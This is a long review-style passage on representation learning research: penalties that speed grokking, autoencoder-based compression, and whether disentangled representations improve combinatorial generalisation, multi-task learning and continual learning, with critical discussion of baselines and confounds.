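| Combining reorderings | 300 | 12.8 | 73 | 49 |

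The largest gain is 52-fold, but the comparison favours the penalty. Each penalised figure is the best from a search over many settings, selected by results on the test problems. The baseline used a fixed amount of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and is the standard way to speed up grokking. When Kazanskii raised it from 0.1 to 1.0, the fully connected network learned addition in about 27,000 steps without the penalty, which reduces the penalty's advantage to about fourfold. The settings also did not transfer well between tasks. With the schedule that worked for addition, the network learning to combine reorderings still needed about 177,000 steps on average.

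The penalty halved the time a transformer with 32 dimensions took to learn addition, but it made wider transformers worse. All five runs generalised within the limit without the penalty at both 64 and 128 dimensions, but only two did with it at 64 and one at 128. Kazanskii kept the target at four dimensions throughout, and a higher target might have worked. The penalty also does not correct for shrinking activations. The fully connected network limits this problem by normalising each hidden layer, but the transformer does not normalise the activations that the penalty acts on, which may be one reason why the transformer gained less.

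Kazanskii found that the number of dimensions in use always fell before a network generalised, and suggests that the fall helps to cause generalisation. But in the fully connected network without a penalty, the last hidden layer had lost half its effective dimensions after about 19,000 steps, and the network did not generalise until about 283,000. This long delay makes the suggestion less convincing, because losing dimensions was not enough to make the network generalise.

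Concentrating the variance does not always help, either. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) describes a penalty that discourages this when the first principal component accounts for more than 20 percent of a layer's variance. The penalty improved the accuracy of large image networks in which one component had become dominant.

### How a unified factored organizer works

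Sheppard and colleagues designed their version to produce unified factored representations. They start from the regular activation maps of the networks bred on Picbreeder. They reason that such maps should be easier to compress, and call the autoencoder that does the compressing a unified factored organizer (UFO). Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the main network on a batch of examples and record the activations of its hidden neurons. Rescale each neuron's activations to mean 0 and variance 1, so that shrinking them cannot lower the penalty.
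2. Pass the activations through the autoencoder, together with a label for the layer they came from, and compute the average squared error, L_aux.
3. Hold the autoencoder fixed and update the main network to reduce L_task + λ(t)L_aux.
4. Hold the main network fixed and update the autoencoder, using only the examples that it already reconstructs best.

The weight λ(t) is zero at first and then rises to a set level, which gives the main network time to begin fitting its data.

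Step 4 is the main departure from earlier methods. It updates the autoencoder on only some of the examples, which is meant to keep it from learning mostly from the most irregular activations, since these cause the largest errors. If the autoencoder got better at reproducing those activations, the main network would be under less pressure to change them. In the division experiments, the share of examples used starts at a quarter or a half and falls to a tenth.

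There are two versions, which reconstruct different parts of a table of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron. The per-layer version reconstructs rows, each holding a layer's response to one input. The per-neuron version reconstructs columns, each holding one neuron's response to every input. The per-neuron version is closer to the original idea, since a column is an activation map, but it needs an entry for every possible input. That means 65,536 entries for a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, and it would be impractical for a language model. Both versions can also compress attention weights, which determine how much a token takes from each earlier token.

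The penalty pushes a layer towards a smoother representation, not just one with fewer dimensions. A picture-drawing network computes everything about a pixel from two coordinates, so the activations of any layer already lie on a two-dimensional surface, however disorderly the network is. The per-layer autoencoder for pictures has a four-number bottleneck, which should be more than enough to locate a point on that surface. But the autoencoder lacks the capacity to follow a badly crumpled surface.

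### The butterfly

In the first test, Sheppard and colleagues trained networks with and without a UFO for 50,000 steps to reproduce the Picbreeder butterfly. The network without a UFO had mostly irregular maps and a few symmetrical ones. In the best networks with a UFO, many more maps were symmetrical, and some showed recognisable parts of the butterfly. The per-layer version produced many neurons that traced the main shape, while the per-neuron version produced many near-copies of a few regular maps.

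Both versions drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the ordinary network did. The results also varied with the random seed, and with an unlucky seed or poor settings the network could miss much of the picture. The researchers chose the settings by trial and error and judged the maps by eye. They do not report a measure of regularity or the share of seeds that succeeded.

The near-copies count against the claim that this representation is unified, because a unified representation should compute each concept only once. A penalty on reconstruction error doesn't discourage duplicates, since a set of maps is easiest to compress when they are all alike.

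### Division modulo 97

In the second test, Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97 and counted the steps until it got at least 99 percent of the other half right. They used eight seeds for each method. Without a UFO, the median was 98,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.03 and 1,255,000 steps with no weight decay.

The table gives the medians with a UFO, in thousands of steps. Two controls show which parts of the method matter. The non-selective autoencoder learns from all the examples, and the fixed one keeps its random starting weights. Brackets show how many runs succeeded when fewer than eight did.

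| What the UFO compresses | Selective | Non-selective | Fixed | Selective, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, per neuron | 48 (7) | 79 | 92 | – (1) |
| Attention, per connection | 8 | 38 | – (1) | 11 (6) |
| Activations, per layer | 31 | 59 | 41 | 66 |
| Attention, per layer | 13 | 41 | 33 | 16 |

With weight decay, the best median is about 12 times lower than the baseline, and without weight decay it is about 114 times lower. The second result is less reliable, since two of the eight runs did not generalise within the limit of 4 million steps, while all eight ordinary runs did. Per-neuron compression of activations without weight decay failed in seven of eight runs, but the per-layer versions always succeeded.

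Selective updates beat non-selective ones in all four comparisons, so that part of the design seems to work. The results with the fixed autoencoder fit the theory less well. It has learned nothing about regularity, yet in the per-layer version it cut the median for activations from 98,000 to 41,000 steps. An autoencoder that learns lowered the median only a little further, to 31,000. For attention, learning mattered more, cutting the median from 33,000 to 13,000. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that even a random autoencoder with two numbers in its middle pushes the network to handle all problems in a few shared ways. If so, much of the per-layer gain for activations comes from a low-dimensional constraint, and the autoencoder's model of good representations adds relatively little.

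The largest gains also came from attention weights. For the activations, the improvement with weight decay was only two- to threefold. The researchers suggest that attention may matter more to the rule the network learns, or that attention weights may just be easier to compress because there are fewer of them.

As with the earlier penalty, the baseline may be too weak. The researchers used only one value of weight decay, chosen because the ordinary network generalised reliably at about 100,000 steps with it. Kazanskii used a different network, but stronger weight decay had a large effect there, which suggests that tuning it would narrow the gap here too.

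Counting steps also leaves out how much computing time each one takes. In the per-neuron version, the autoencoder has 9,312 inputs, 9,312 outputs and hidden layers of 128 units. That gives it about 2.4 million weights, roughly six times the transformer's 0.4 million. Kazanskii did measure time, and on addition the penalty cut it from about 13,000 seconds to 670. Estimating the variances from a quarter of the examples reduced it further, to about 280 seconds.

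### Compressible does not mean disentangled

In the earlier two-unit layer for colour and size, a rotation does not change the variances along the principal components, so Kazanskii's penalty is the same for the aligned and the rotated code. A UFO need not favour the aligned code either. The per-layer version can describe either code with two numbers per ball. In the per-neuron version, two numbers per neuron are enough for either code, because the maps c − s and c + s are combinations of the maps c and s. These methods might simplify a disorderly computation, but they give no clear reason for each factor to get its own unit.

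In a language model, a soft bottleneck could even increase one kind of entanglement. It might lead a layer with thousands of sparse features to pack them into overlapping directions, as the narrow layer did in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Sheppard and colleagues have not yet tried UFOs on language models, and their current design relies on sequences of fixed length in which each position always has the same role.

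Faster grokking is only indirect evidence about representations. *Representation Geometry Mediates Neural Circuit Formation* compared five training methods with 20 seeds each. After proper tuning, the networks all generalised at about the same time, although their representations differed greatly in how evenly they used their dimensions. *The Geometric Origin of Grokking* reports faster generalisation from a loss that pushes representations apart, which seems closer to the opposite of compression. A network can evidently generalise sooner for several reasons, and the division experiment does not show that unified representations were the reason.

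Applying Kumar and colleagues' weight sweeps to the butterfly networks would be a more direct test. Sheppard and colleagues show activation maps but report no such sweeps. If a UFO does more than make the activation maps look tidier, changing a single weight in a network trained with one should alter the butterfly's wings while preserving their symmetry.

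## Do disentangled representations handle new combinations better?

Combinatorial generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of values that each appeared in training. For example, a network that has grokked division modulo 97 can solve problems that pair familiar numbers in new ways. Similarly, a large red ball is a new combination if the training data included large balls and red balls, but every red ball was small.

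*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) gives the usual argument that disentangled representations should make new combinations easy to handle because each stored value is still familiar.

The argument works only if the encoder keeps the factors separate in unfamiliar pictures and whatever uses the code also generalises. Suppose training includes small blue, small red and large blue balls, and the network has one unit for colour and another that computes "large and blue". On these three kinds of ball, the second unit always equals size, so the code looks perfectly aligned with the factors. For a large red ball, however, that unit outputs 0, as if the ball were small. Even if the encoder produced the right code, (1, 1) for red and large, the decoder has never received that code, and nothing in training determines what it will draw.

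The factors don't need their own units either, as long as their effects on the activations add together. In the rotated code, the activations for a large red ball are the sum of those for a small red ball and a large blue one. A linear probe that gets the colour of the three training balls right will therefore also get the colour of the large red ball right, just as it would with the aligned code.

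Experiments on this question seem to contradict one another. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how many combinations they left out of training, which part of the network they tested, and whether they could isolate the effect of disentanglement.

### How much training leaves out

*Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) removed combinations such as a thick 7 or a narrow 0 from the training digits and found that a disentangled autoencoder could still reconstruct them. But Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* that the study had no entangled autoencoder for comparison, and that one might have done just as well.

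They made that comparison with ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs of several strengths, trained on dSprites and Shapes3D. They also trained a decoder on its own and gave it the true factor values, which are a perfectly disentangled code. These were the tests on dSprites:

| Missing from training | Approximate share of combinations | Reconstruction of the missing pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Small ellipses in one corner, at certain angles | 0.4% | Succeeded |
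| All squares in the right half | 17% | Failed |
| All shapes in the right half | 50% | Failed |

When every shape is missing from the right half, the positions themselves are new, so the model has to extrapolate, not just handle a new combination. The Shapes3D results followed the same pattern.

More disentangled models did not pass more of the tests, but they failed differently. When the test called for a square on the right, the entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. The decoder given perfect codes had a lower average error but still could not draw the missing squares.

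Montero and colleagues conclude that the models were interpolating. If only a few ellipses are missing, the training data still include very similar ellipses at neighbouring sizes, angles and positions, but if all the squares on one side are missing, the models have much less to interpolate from. Interpolation could also explain the success with thick and narrow digits.

Reconstruction might not train a network strongly enough to combine factors. In another task, the model therefore received two pictures and an instruction, such as to redraw the first picture with the shape from the second. With only the ellipses missing, the average loss was no higher on the missing combinations (14) than in training (37). With a larger range missing, it rose from 50 in training to 346 on the missing combinations. The code was also less disentangled in that condition (0.71 against 0.96), which may explain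 part of the increase. But the decoder failed even with perfect codes, so better codes alone would not have solved the problem.

### Encoder or decoder?

The 2021 experiments did not settle whether the encoders had produced the right codes. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined this with the same two-picture task, which produced highly disentangled codes on the training combinations. For combinations missing from training, the encoder often gave the picture the wrong code, close to codes it had produced in training. For example, a square on the right might get the code of an ellipse on the right.

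They then removed the decoder and trained encoders to output the true factor values. The encoders made the same kind of mistake on the missing combinations. Both of the argument's extra assumptions are therefore false for these networks, since a decoder can fail even with perfect codes and an encoder can fail even with perfect training targets.

Success also depends on which factors are combined. Every failure in the 2022 study involved shape together with position or colour. The researchers call such factors interactive because they jointly determine the same pixels. The models succeeded when the combinations left out were certain pairings of floor and wall colour, which affect different pixels. The models also succeeded with new combinations of an object's shape and the background colour. A network can handle these cases by reading each factor from its own part of the picture, without learning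 how factors combine.

This is a plausible explanation, but the two kinds of test also differed in size. The floor and wall test left out about one combination in 16, while the test that removed half the colours of the pill-shaped object left out one in eight. Interaction also does not always cause failure. One model with a different decoder could place circles in the middle of a picture after seeing them only around the edges, but it failed a similar test when the pictures contained both triangles and squares and only one of the shapes was missing from the middle.

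Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) found a similar contrast in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods to predict the factors from pictures, using about 30 percent of each dataset. Accuracy on combinations missing from the training data dropped sharply on MPI3D, a set of photographs of objects on a robot arm, but much less on Shapes3D. In Shapes3D the floor, walls and object stay in roughly the same places, so a model can read most colours from fixed spots, whereas in MPI3D it has to find the object first.

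When one factor took a value outside the training range, the models usually still predicted the other factors correctly, but their predictions for that factor tended to be too close to its training average.

One result from this study seems to support the original argument. A small network trained to read out the factors from a perfectly disentangled code reached an R² of at least 0.99 on the test pictures. This does not contradict the decoder's failure, because reading the factors from such a code is little more than copying numbers, whereas a decoder has to generate a picture of a square in a new place. The code was also perfect for the test pictures, which would require an encoder that had already generalised.

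### How a decoder loses the separation

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied decoders that receive perfectly disentangled codes. Their decoder drew a blurred spot from its horizontal and vertical position. The training data left out a square region of positions but included every horizontal and every vertical position in other combinations. When given a position inside the missing region, the decoder drew several spots. It had overlaid training pictures that had the same horizontal position and training pictures that had the same vertical position.

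The researchers then tracked the two factors through the decoder's layers. If a is the change in a layer's activations when the spot moves slightly sideways, and b the change when it moves slightly up, their score is

1 − |a · b| / (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²).

The score is 1 if the two changes are perpendicular and 0.5 if they are identical. It fell in deeper layers, so the decoder was mixing factors that it had received separately. But the fall was fairly gradual, and the score alone doesn't show that this mixing caused the failure.

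Changing the training data gave stronger evidence. The researchers added pictures of a single vertical or horizontal stripe, each showing one coordinate without the other. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross for a new pair of coordinates. After also training on some spots from outside the missing region, it learned to keep only the place where the stripes meet and could then draw spots inside the region.

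Adding stripes also reduced the amount of data required. The number of pictures a network needed to reach 90 percent accuracy grew with the cube of the image's width when it trained only on spots, but in proportion to the width when it also trained on stripes. Doubling the width therefore required about eight times as many pictures without stripes and about twice as many with them.

A similar improvement came from giving each coordinate value its own two-dimensional map inside the network and penalising complicated maps. Both methods keep the factors separate in a form close to the final picture, instead of only in an abstract code at the start. Both also require knowing the factors in advance, and the stripe method needs pictures that show each factor alone. Such pictures are easy to make for a spot's coordinates but hard to make for shape and size, because any drawn shape has a size.

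### Is disentanglement the cause?

Across the models that Schott and colleagues trained for disentanglement, the DCI score correlated with accuracy at 0.63. But they computed DCI on the test pictures as well as the training pictures, so an encoder that misplaces combinations missing from training gets a lower DCI. Part of the correlation therefore comes from how they computed the score. The disentangled models also did worse overall than networks trained directly on labels.

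Entangled codes can sometimes generalise. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* trained autoencoders on Shapes3D pictures in which an object's size was strongly correlated with the viewing angle. The models tended to mix the two factors, with a mean entanglement score of 0.38 for this pair, compared with a median of 0.09 for uncorrelated pairs. The paper looked closely at one model, in which two units each depended on both factors, much as in the rotated code. This model could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that had effectively no chance of appearing in training. The codes for these combinations continued the grid formed by the codes for the training pictures.

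This is one selected model, but it fits the two-unit example. Such mixing is fairly easy to undo. With 100 labelled pictures, a linear correction reduced the average entanglement score of the pair from 0.38 to 0.17. Models trained with another method, on pairs of pictures that differed in a single factor, often reached a perfect DCI score despite the correlation.

The best evidence for disentanglement concerns how quickly a second network learns from the representation. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) used puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices, which are common in intelligence tests. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. One to three factors stay constant in each row, and the network has to choose which of six candidate pictures continues the pattern. The researchers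 trained 360 autoencoders, then trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the autoencoders' codes.

Early in training, the reasoning networks did better with more disentangled codes. The FactorVAE score predicted their accuracy much better than reconstruction error did, which suggests that how the codes arranged information mattered, as well as how much they held. The link between disentanglement and accuracy was strong for about the first 20,000 steps and had largely disappeared by 100,000. At 32 puzzles per step, the first 20,000 steps used 640,000 puzzles, so the sample was small only in relative terms. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on Shapes3D with a different kind of autoencoder and also found a benefit only at low sample sizes.

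These results do not conflict with the failures on new combinations, because the study did not test whether a disentangled code extends to new combinations. Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained the autoencoders without holding out any combinations and drew the test puzzles from the same distribution as the training puzzles. Their results show that a disentangled code can reduce the number of training examples needed.

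Even the saving may not come entirely from separate units. Codes that let a simple classifier read individual factors also led to better reasoning, and some disentanglement scores partly reward this readability. The rotated code can be read this way too. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* similarly says that earlier applications of β-VAEs may have succeeded for other reasons, although it describes the abstract reasoning results as compelling.

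### Models that separate objects

An object-centric model divides a picture into parts instead of compressing the whole picture into one code. In Slot Attention, a widely used design, several vectors called slots compete to represent different regions. The decoder turns each slot into an image separately, then combines the images.

*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) tested this design on Shapes3D, again leaving out half the colours of the pill-shaped object. Slot Attention had a reconstruction error of 9.8 on the missing combinations, compared with 180 for an ordinary autoencoder. The researchers could rarely see any difference when the error was below 20. A suitable architecture can therefore handle at least one of the difficult combinations from 2022, here shape and colour, which affect the same pixels.

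The model did worse on dSprites when half the rotations of the heart were missing. It seemed to identify the shape and angle but drew the heart badly. The average error was only 3.1, and differences usually became visible at 10, so the average evidently did not reflect defects that mattered. The researchers suggest that a new rotation creates new local details. The notch in a heart looks different at every angle, and no other shape in the dataset has one.

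To test this, they drew the twelve pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares. All of them consist of straight edges and right angles, so a shape at a new angle contains only details that already appear in other shapes at that angle. They used a simplified model with one slot, which separates the shape from the background, and left half the rotations of four shapes out of training. The error on the missing pictures was 2.2, compared with 10.6 for an ordinary autoencoder. The model could also reconstruct shapes that were left out of training entirely. Its error was 2.5 with one shape left out and 2.6 with three, then rose to 6.4 with six.

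This success apparently did not depend on a disentangled code for shape. A linear classifier could not identify the shapes from the model's code, and a nonlinear one reached about 98 percent accuracy on familiar combinations but only 50 percent on the missing ones. The model could therefore draw a shape at a new angle even though the shape was hard to identify from its code. Most of these tests used a single random seed, so the exact figures could vary, but the gap between this model and the ordinary autoencoder is large.

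### Diverse data and additive codes

Training data can also make the factors easier to combine. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to recognise two factors at once, such as a digit's colour and identity. They controlled n, the number of values per factor, and k, the number of training combinations that included each value. With n = 3 and k = 2, for example, training included six of the nine combinations.

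In that setting, the classifiers were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78 percent on the other three. This happened even though the researchers chose the best point in training by its test results, which gave the classifiers an unrealistic advantage. Accuracy fell much less for some factors than for others, and in every dataset at least one factor lost no more than 17 percent.

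They then measured whether the factors added up inside the network. They assigned one vector to each colour and one to each digit, and calculated how much of the variation in the activations the sums of these vectors explained. As they increased k, the results changed roughly as follows:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a linear probe | Additivity | Accuracy on missing combinations |
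|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Low | Near chance |
| 25–75% | About 100% | Increasing | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

The probe in this table was trained on all the combinations, so its high accuracy in the middle range shows that the information was present, even though the classifiers failed on many combinations missing from their training data.

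An additive code makes it possible to generalise from far fewer combinations. If the factors add up exactly, the code for a large red ball equals the code for a large blue ball, plus that for a small red ball, minus that for a small blue one. Repeating this step gives the codes for all the missing combinations from a few known ones. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to generalise perfectly, if the vectors for the different values are sufficiently independent. The known combinations also have to link all the values. If red and blue appeared only on circles and squares, and green and yellow only on stars and triangles, no known combination would connect the two groups.

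The classifiers trained from scratch became strongly additive only after seeing most of the combinations, so the theorem did little to reduce the number they needed to see. The experiment also doesn't show that additivity caused their success. The researchers calculated additivity over all the combinations, including those missing from training, so a network that misplaced the missing ones would automatically look less additive. The same problem affects the correlation between DCI and accuracy in Schott and colleagues' study.

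Uselis and colleagues also conclude that more pictures are a poor substitute for more combinations. With four times as many pictures of the same combinations, the classifiers still had drops in accuracy of 60 to 80 percent. But this test used k = 1, so each colour appeared with only one shape or digit. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, a classifier can name the digit by looking at the colour, and no number of similar pictures will reveal the mistake. The test doesn't show how much extra pictures would help if each value appeared in several combinations.

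Large pretrained networks might already have additive codes, because they were trained on far more varied pictures. The researchers tested this with several networks, including CLIP, trained on images and their captions, and DINOv2, trained on images alone. They estimated a vector for each value from two combinations and used these vectors to classify the remaining combinations. On each dataset, the best network exceeded 90 percent accuracy for at least one factor, but no network was perfect. CLIP was strongest on colour and DINOv2 on factors such as shape and orientation, so the codes were additive for only some factors.

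More flexible classifiers trained on the pretrained networks' activations did better than an image network trained from scratch, but they too improved when trained on more combinations. Pretraining data also have gaps. LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, contains few or no examples of many simple word pairs, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple". Collecting more images in the same way would mostly add common pairs, so deliberately adding rare ones may improve combinatorial generalisation more.

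## Do disentangled representations help one network serve many tasks?

Van Steenkiste and colleagues found that a reasoning network needs fewer examples when it works from a disentangled code. The two-unit example doesn't obviously explain why, because a linear probe does equally well on the aligned and rotated codes. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* that encoding factors in separate units helps when each task depends on only a few factors and the model learning the task is trained to use only a few units. Tasks that share a representation often depend on different factors. Sorting fruit by ripeness, for example, requires its colour but not its position.

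### Sparse predictors

Linear mixing of this kind costs nothing if the predictor can use every unit freely. A sparse predictor may use only a few units, and this limit affects two kinds of error:

- Estimation error comes from having too little data. A predictor with fewer units has fewer weights to estimate, so it overfits less, whichever code it uses.
- Approximation error remains even with unlimited data, because none of the permitted predictors is correct. With a disentangled code, the limit adds no such error as long as it allows one unit for each factor the task needs. With an entangled code, the correct predictor may need more units than the limit allows.

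For example, suppose the task is to report colour and the predictor may use only one unit. In the aligned code, one unit stores colour exactly. In the rotated code, colour is (h₁ + h₂)/√2, so recovering it requires both units. If colour and size are independent with equal variance, either rotated unit alone explains only half of the variance in colour, and more data cannot increase that share.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation with 100 correlated factors, 5 of which determined the quantity to be predicted. They compared linear regressions on the true factors with regressions on a random rotation of them, using both lasso, which puts an L1 penalty on the weights, and ridge, which penalises their squares.

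With 25 examples, lasso on the true factors reached an R² above 0.5, while every other combination of method and factors was close to zero. Lasso reached its best performance with 50 examples on the true factors and 150 on the rotated factors. Ridge did equally well on both sets of factors because rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. Lasso's advantage on the true factors shrank when the task depended on more of them, and all the methods performed about equally well with enough data.

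The two codes differ only by a rotation, so the comparison isolates the effect of entanglement. It is an ideal case, though, because the researchers supplied the true factors. A learned code might lack some of them or mix them nonlinearly.

They also tried sparse predictors on miniImageNet, where a classifier must learn new classes of photographs from a few examples. Each classifier had 16,000 features and at most 25 examples, which should favour a sparse predictor. Accuracy at about 30 percent sparsity was about the same as without a sparsity penalty, and it fell as sparsity increased further. If the features had been disentangled and each task had needed only a few of them, accuracy should have risen. Nobody has a list of true factors for these photographs, so we can't tell which condition failed.

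### Sparse and shared features

A sparse predictor does not discourage duplicate features. Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, therefore add a second penalty. Their network computes one set of features for all tasks, and each task has its own linear classifier. Up to scaling, the penalty on the classifiers is

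α Σ|w| + βH, with H = −Σ q_m ln q_m,

where the w are the classifiers' weights and q_m is the share of their total absolute weight that falls on feature m, over a batch of tasks. The first term makes each task use few features. The second is an entropy, which is low when the tasks concentrate on the same features.

Suppose a layer stores a copy of colour in each of two units, and two tasks both need colour. If each task uses a different copy, the shares are (0.5, 0.5) and H is 0.69. If both use the same copy, H is 0. The sum of absolute weights is the same either way, so only the sharing penalty favours using the same copy.

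Fumero and colleagues tested the penalties on 18 tasks with dSprites pictures. Each task depended on two factors out of three, and the layer had six units. The table gives DCI scores out of 100:

| Penalties | DCI |
|---|---|
| None | 27.8 |
| Sparsity only | 71.9 |
| Sparsity and sharing, β = 0.2 | 98.8 |
| Sparsity and sharing, β = 0.4 | 30.5 |

They attribute the middling score for sparsity alone to split or duplicated features. But duplicates by themselves do not lower DCI disentanglement, as the "colour twice" code shows, so some units probably also mixed factors.

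The separation collapsed when β rose above about 0.25. H is lowest when every task relies on a single unit, so a strong sharing penalty pushes the network to encode several factors in a few units. The right strength may also differ between tasks, and Fumero and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that they used one setting for all of them.

Better disentanglement barely changed accuracy on familiar kinds of task. With randomly chosen tasks on dSprites, the penalties raised DCI from 16.6 to 69.9 but accuracy only from 94.4 to 95.8 percent. On Shapes3D, DCI doubled and accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points.

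The benefit was much larger on more complicated tasks. Fumero and colleagues trained networks on yes-or-no tasks that involved at most two factors, such as whether a picture shows a big object on the left, then tested them on tasks that involved three to five. With the penalties, accuracy rose from 72.6 to 83.0 percent for three factors and from 59.9 to 76.8 percent for five. On the tasks used in training, it rose by only 4.5 points. Because the networks differed only in the penalties, this is good evidence that the penalties help, and the rise in DCI suggests that disentanglement is the reason.

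They then applied the method to real data in which the test conditions differed from training. The table shows accuracy in percent. For the last two datasets it is the accuracy on the group of examples where each method did worst:

| Dataset | What changes | Ordinary training | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style of picture, such as photograph or sketch | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.4 | 78.4 |
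| OfficeHome | Style of picture | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied the tissue images | 70.3 | 74.1 |
| Waterbirds | Background behind a bird | 52.1 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | Social group that a comment mentions | 56.5 | 75.5 |

The gains are largest where the training data contain a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, for example, about 95 percent of the training pictures show water birds on water and land birds on land, so a network can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. On VLCS the gain was small, and CORAL, an established method for handling differences between training and test data, scored slightly higher at 78.8.

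These results are weaker evidence for disentanglement than the ones on artificial pictures, because Fumero and colleagues could not measure disentanglement on real data. They also trained their network on a stream of small tasks, some of which happen to lack the misleading shortcut, but did not train the ordinary network this way. Training a network on the same stream without the penalties would show how much the stream and the penalties each contribute.

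The method also had no clear advantage at learning new classes from miniImageNet. With one example per class, it reached 60.1 percent accuracy, compared with 54.2 percent for the method of Lachapelle and colleagues and 62.6 percent for MetaOptNet, an earlier method that uses neither penalty.

### When many tasks separate the factors

Training on many tasks can itself produce a disentangled representation. Lachapelle and colleagues proved this for sparse predictors and tested it on Shapes3D, using tasks that each depended on a random subset of the factors. Their method kept a high MCC even when the factors were strongly correlated. Such correlation can inflate the MCC of mixed codes, but a competing method that assumes independent factors had a much lower MCC.

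Sparse predictors favor the true factors only if the tasks are varied enough. Suppose there are three factors, and the only tasks are to predict the sum of each pair. Lachapelle and colleagues construct a code in which every unit mixes all three factors, yet each task still needs only two units, the same number as with the true factors.

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found that factors can separate without any sparsity penalty. They started with a code that deliberately tangled five hidden variables. Only about 4 percent of its units were active on any input, but each unit responded to particular combinations of the variables.

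They trained a second network to perform several yes-or-no tasks from this code. Each task asked whether a random weighted sum of the five variables was positive. They then examined the layer before the output with two tests:

1. Train a linear classifier on a new task using only half of the range of possible inputs, and test it on the other half. This is like learning to tell red from blue on small balls and then trying it on large ones.
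2. Do the same with a linear regression that predicts the exact value of one variable.

Johnston and Fusi found that the classifier exceeded 90 percent accuracy once the network had trained on 8 tasks, and the regression exceeded an R² of 0.8 with 9 tasks. Given few examples of a new task, a classifier could also learn it almost as well from the network's representation as from the variables themselves.

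This happens because the answers to all the tasks depend on the same five variables. Together, the answers vary in roughly five dimensions no matter how many tasks there are, so the network can perform every task by representing those five variables. With fewer tasks than variables, it can discard information the tasks don't need. For example, a network trained on a single task collapsed the variables onto one dimension.

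Tasks that applied to only part of the range of inputs also produced the separation, but the network then needed 14 of them. The separation did not appear when Johnston and Fusi divided the range into a grid and gave each cell a random label, because such tasks have almost nothing in common. But when they combined 15 of the original tasks with more than 45 grid tasks, most of the separation remained. A network apparently needs enough tasks that share the same variables, even if most of its tasks do not. According to the abstract, the same effect occurs with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers.

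These representations are disentangled only in the sense that each variable adds its contribution along a separate direction. The rotated code would pass both tests, and tasks based on random weighted sums do not favour aligning variables with units. The tests also define separation by how well a linear model generalises, so the experiment cannot show that separation causes generalisation.

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reports a similar effect in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The networks developed a shared, disentangled representation of the hidden variables as a two-dimensional sheet of stable states. According to the paper, each task regularises the others by stopping the representation from collapsing to what a single task needs.

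### Reinforcement and continual learning

In offline meta-reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recordings of many related tasks. When it meets a new task, it has to use its recent experience to infer what has changed. An encoder condenses that experience into a short code, which the agent uses to choose its actions.

In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder together with a model that predicts the agent's internal states several steps ahead. They tested it on a simulated cheetah whose target speed and torso length varied between tasks. The encoder's codes scored better on DCI and InfoMEC than codes from encoders trained to predict the raw observations.

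On average, the agents also succeeded more often on 50 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with new goals for each task. Their reported success rates averaged about 54 percent, compared with 47 percent for the best competitor. For this comparison, Nakhaei and colleagues combined their method with a loss that pushes the codes of different tasks apart. The new method succeeded 93 percent of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, compared with 43 percent for the best competitor, but only 7 percent of the time at picking an object out of a hole, compared with 30 percent. All the methods performed poorly on entirely new kinds of task.

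The measured rise in success correlates with disentanglement, but disentanglement may not have caused it. Predicting several steps ahead also left fewer neurons inactive and made the encoder's features less correlated, and either change could have helped the agents.

In continual learning, a network that learns something new often overwrites what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning*, Rawlinson and Kowadlo (2026) suggest that a disentangled memory can prevent this. Their agent plays a mouse that meets animals, plants and food in a garden. The agent can ask a language model questions such as "Is it red?" before deciding whether to approach, eat, hide or run away.

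The agent's memory works as follows:

1. Multiply the encoded answers and the possible action by a fixed random matrix, which gives one number for each memory cell.
2. Select the k cells with the largest numbers.
3. Add up the values in those cells to predict the reward.
4. After the action, correct only those values.

Rawlinson and Kowadlo first trained the agent without deadly nightshade or fly agaric mushrooms, so it learned that red plants were good to eat. They then trained it only on these two poisonous species. The sparse memory learned to avoid them and kept its performance on everything else. An ordinary two-layer network learned to avoid them more slowly and permanently lost some of its earlier performance.

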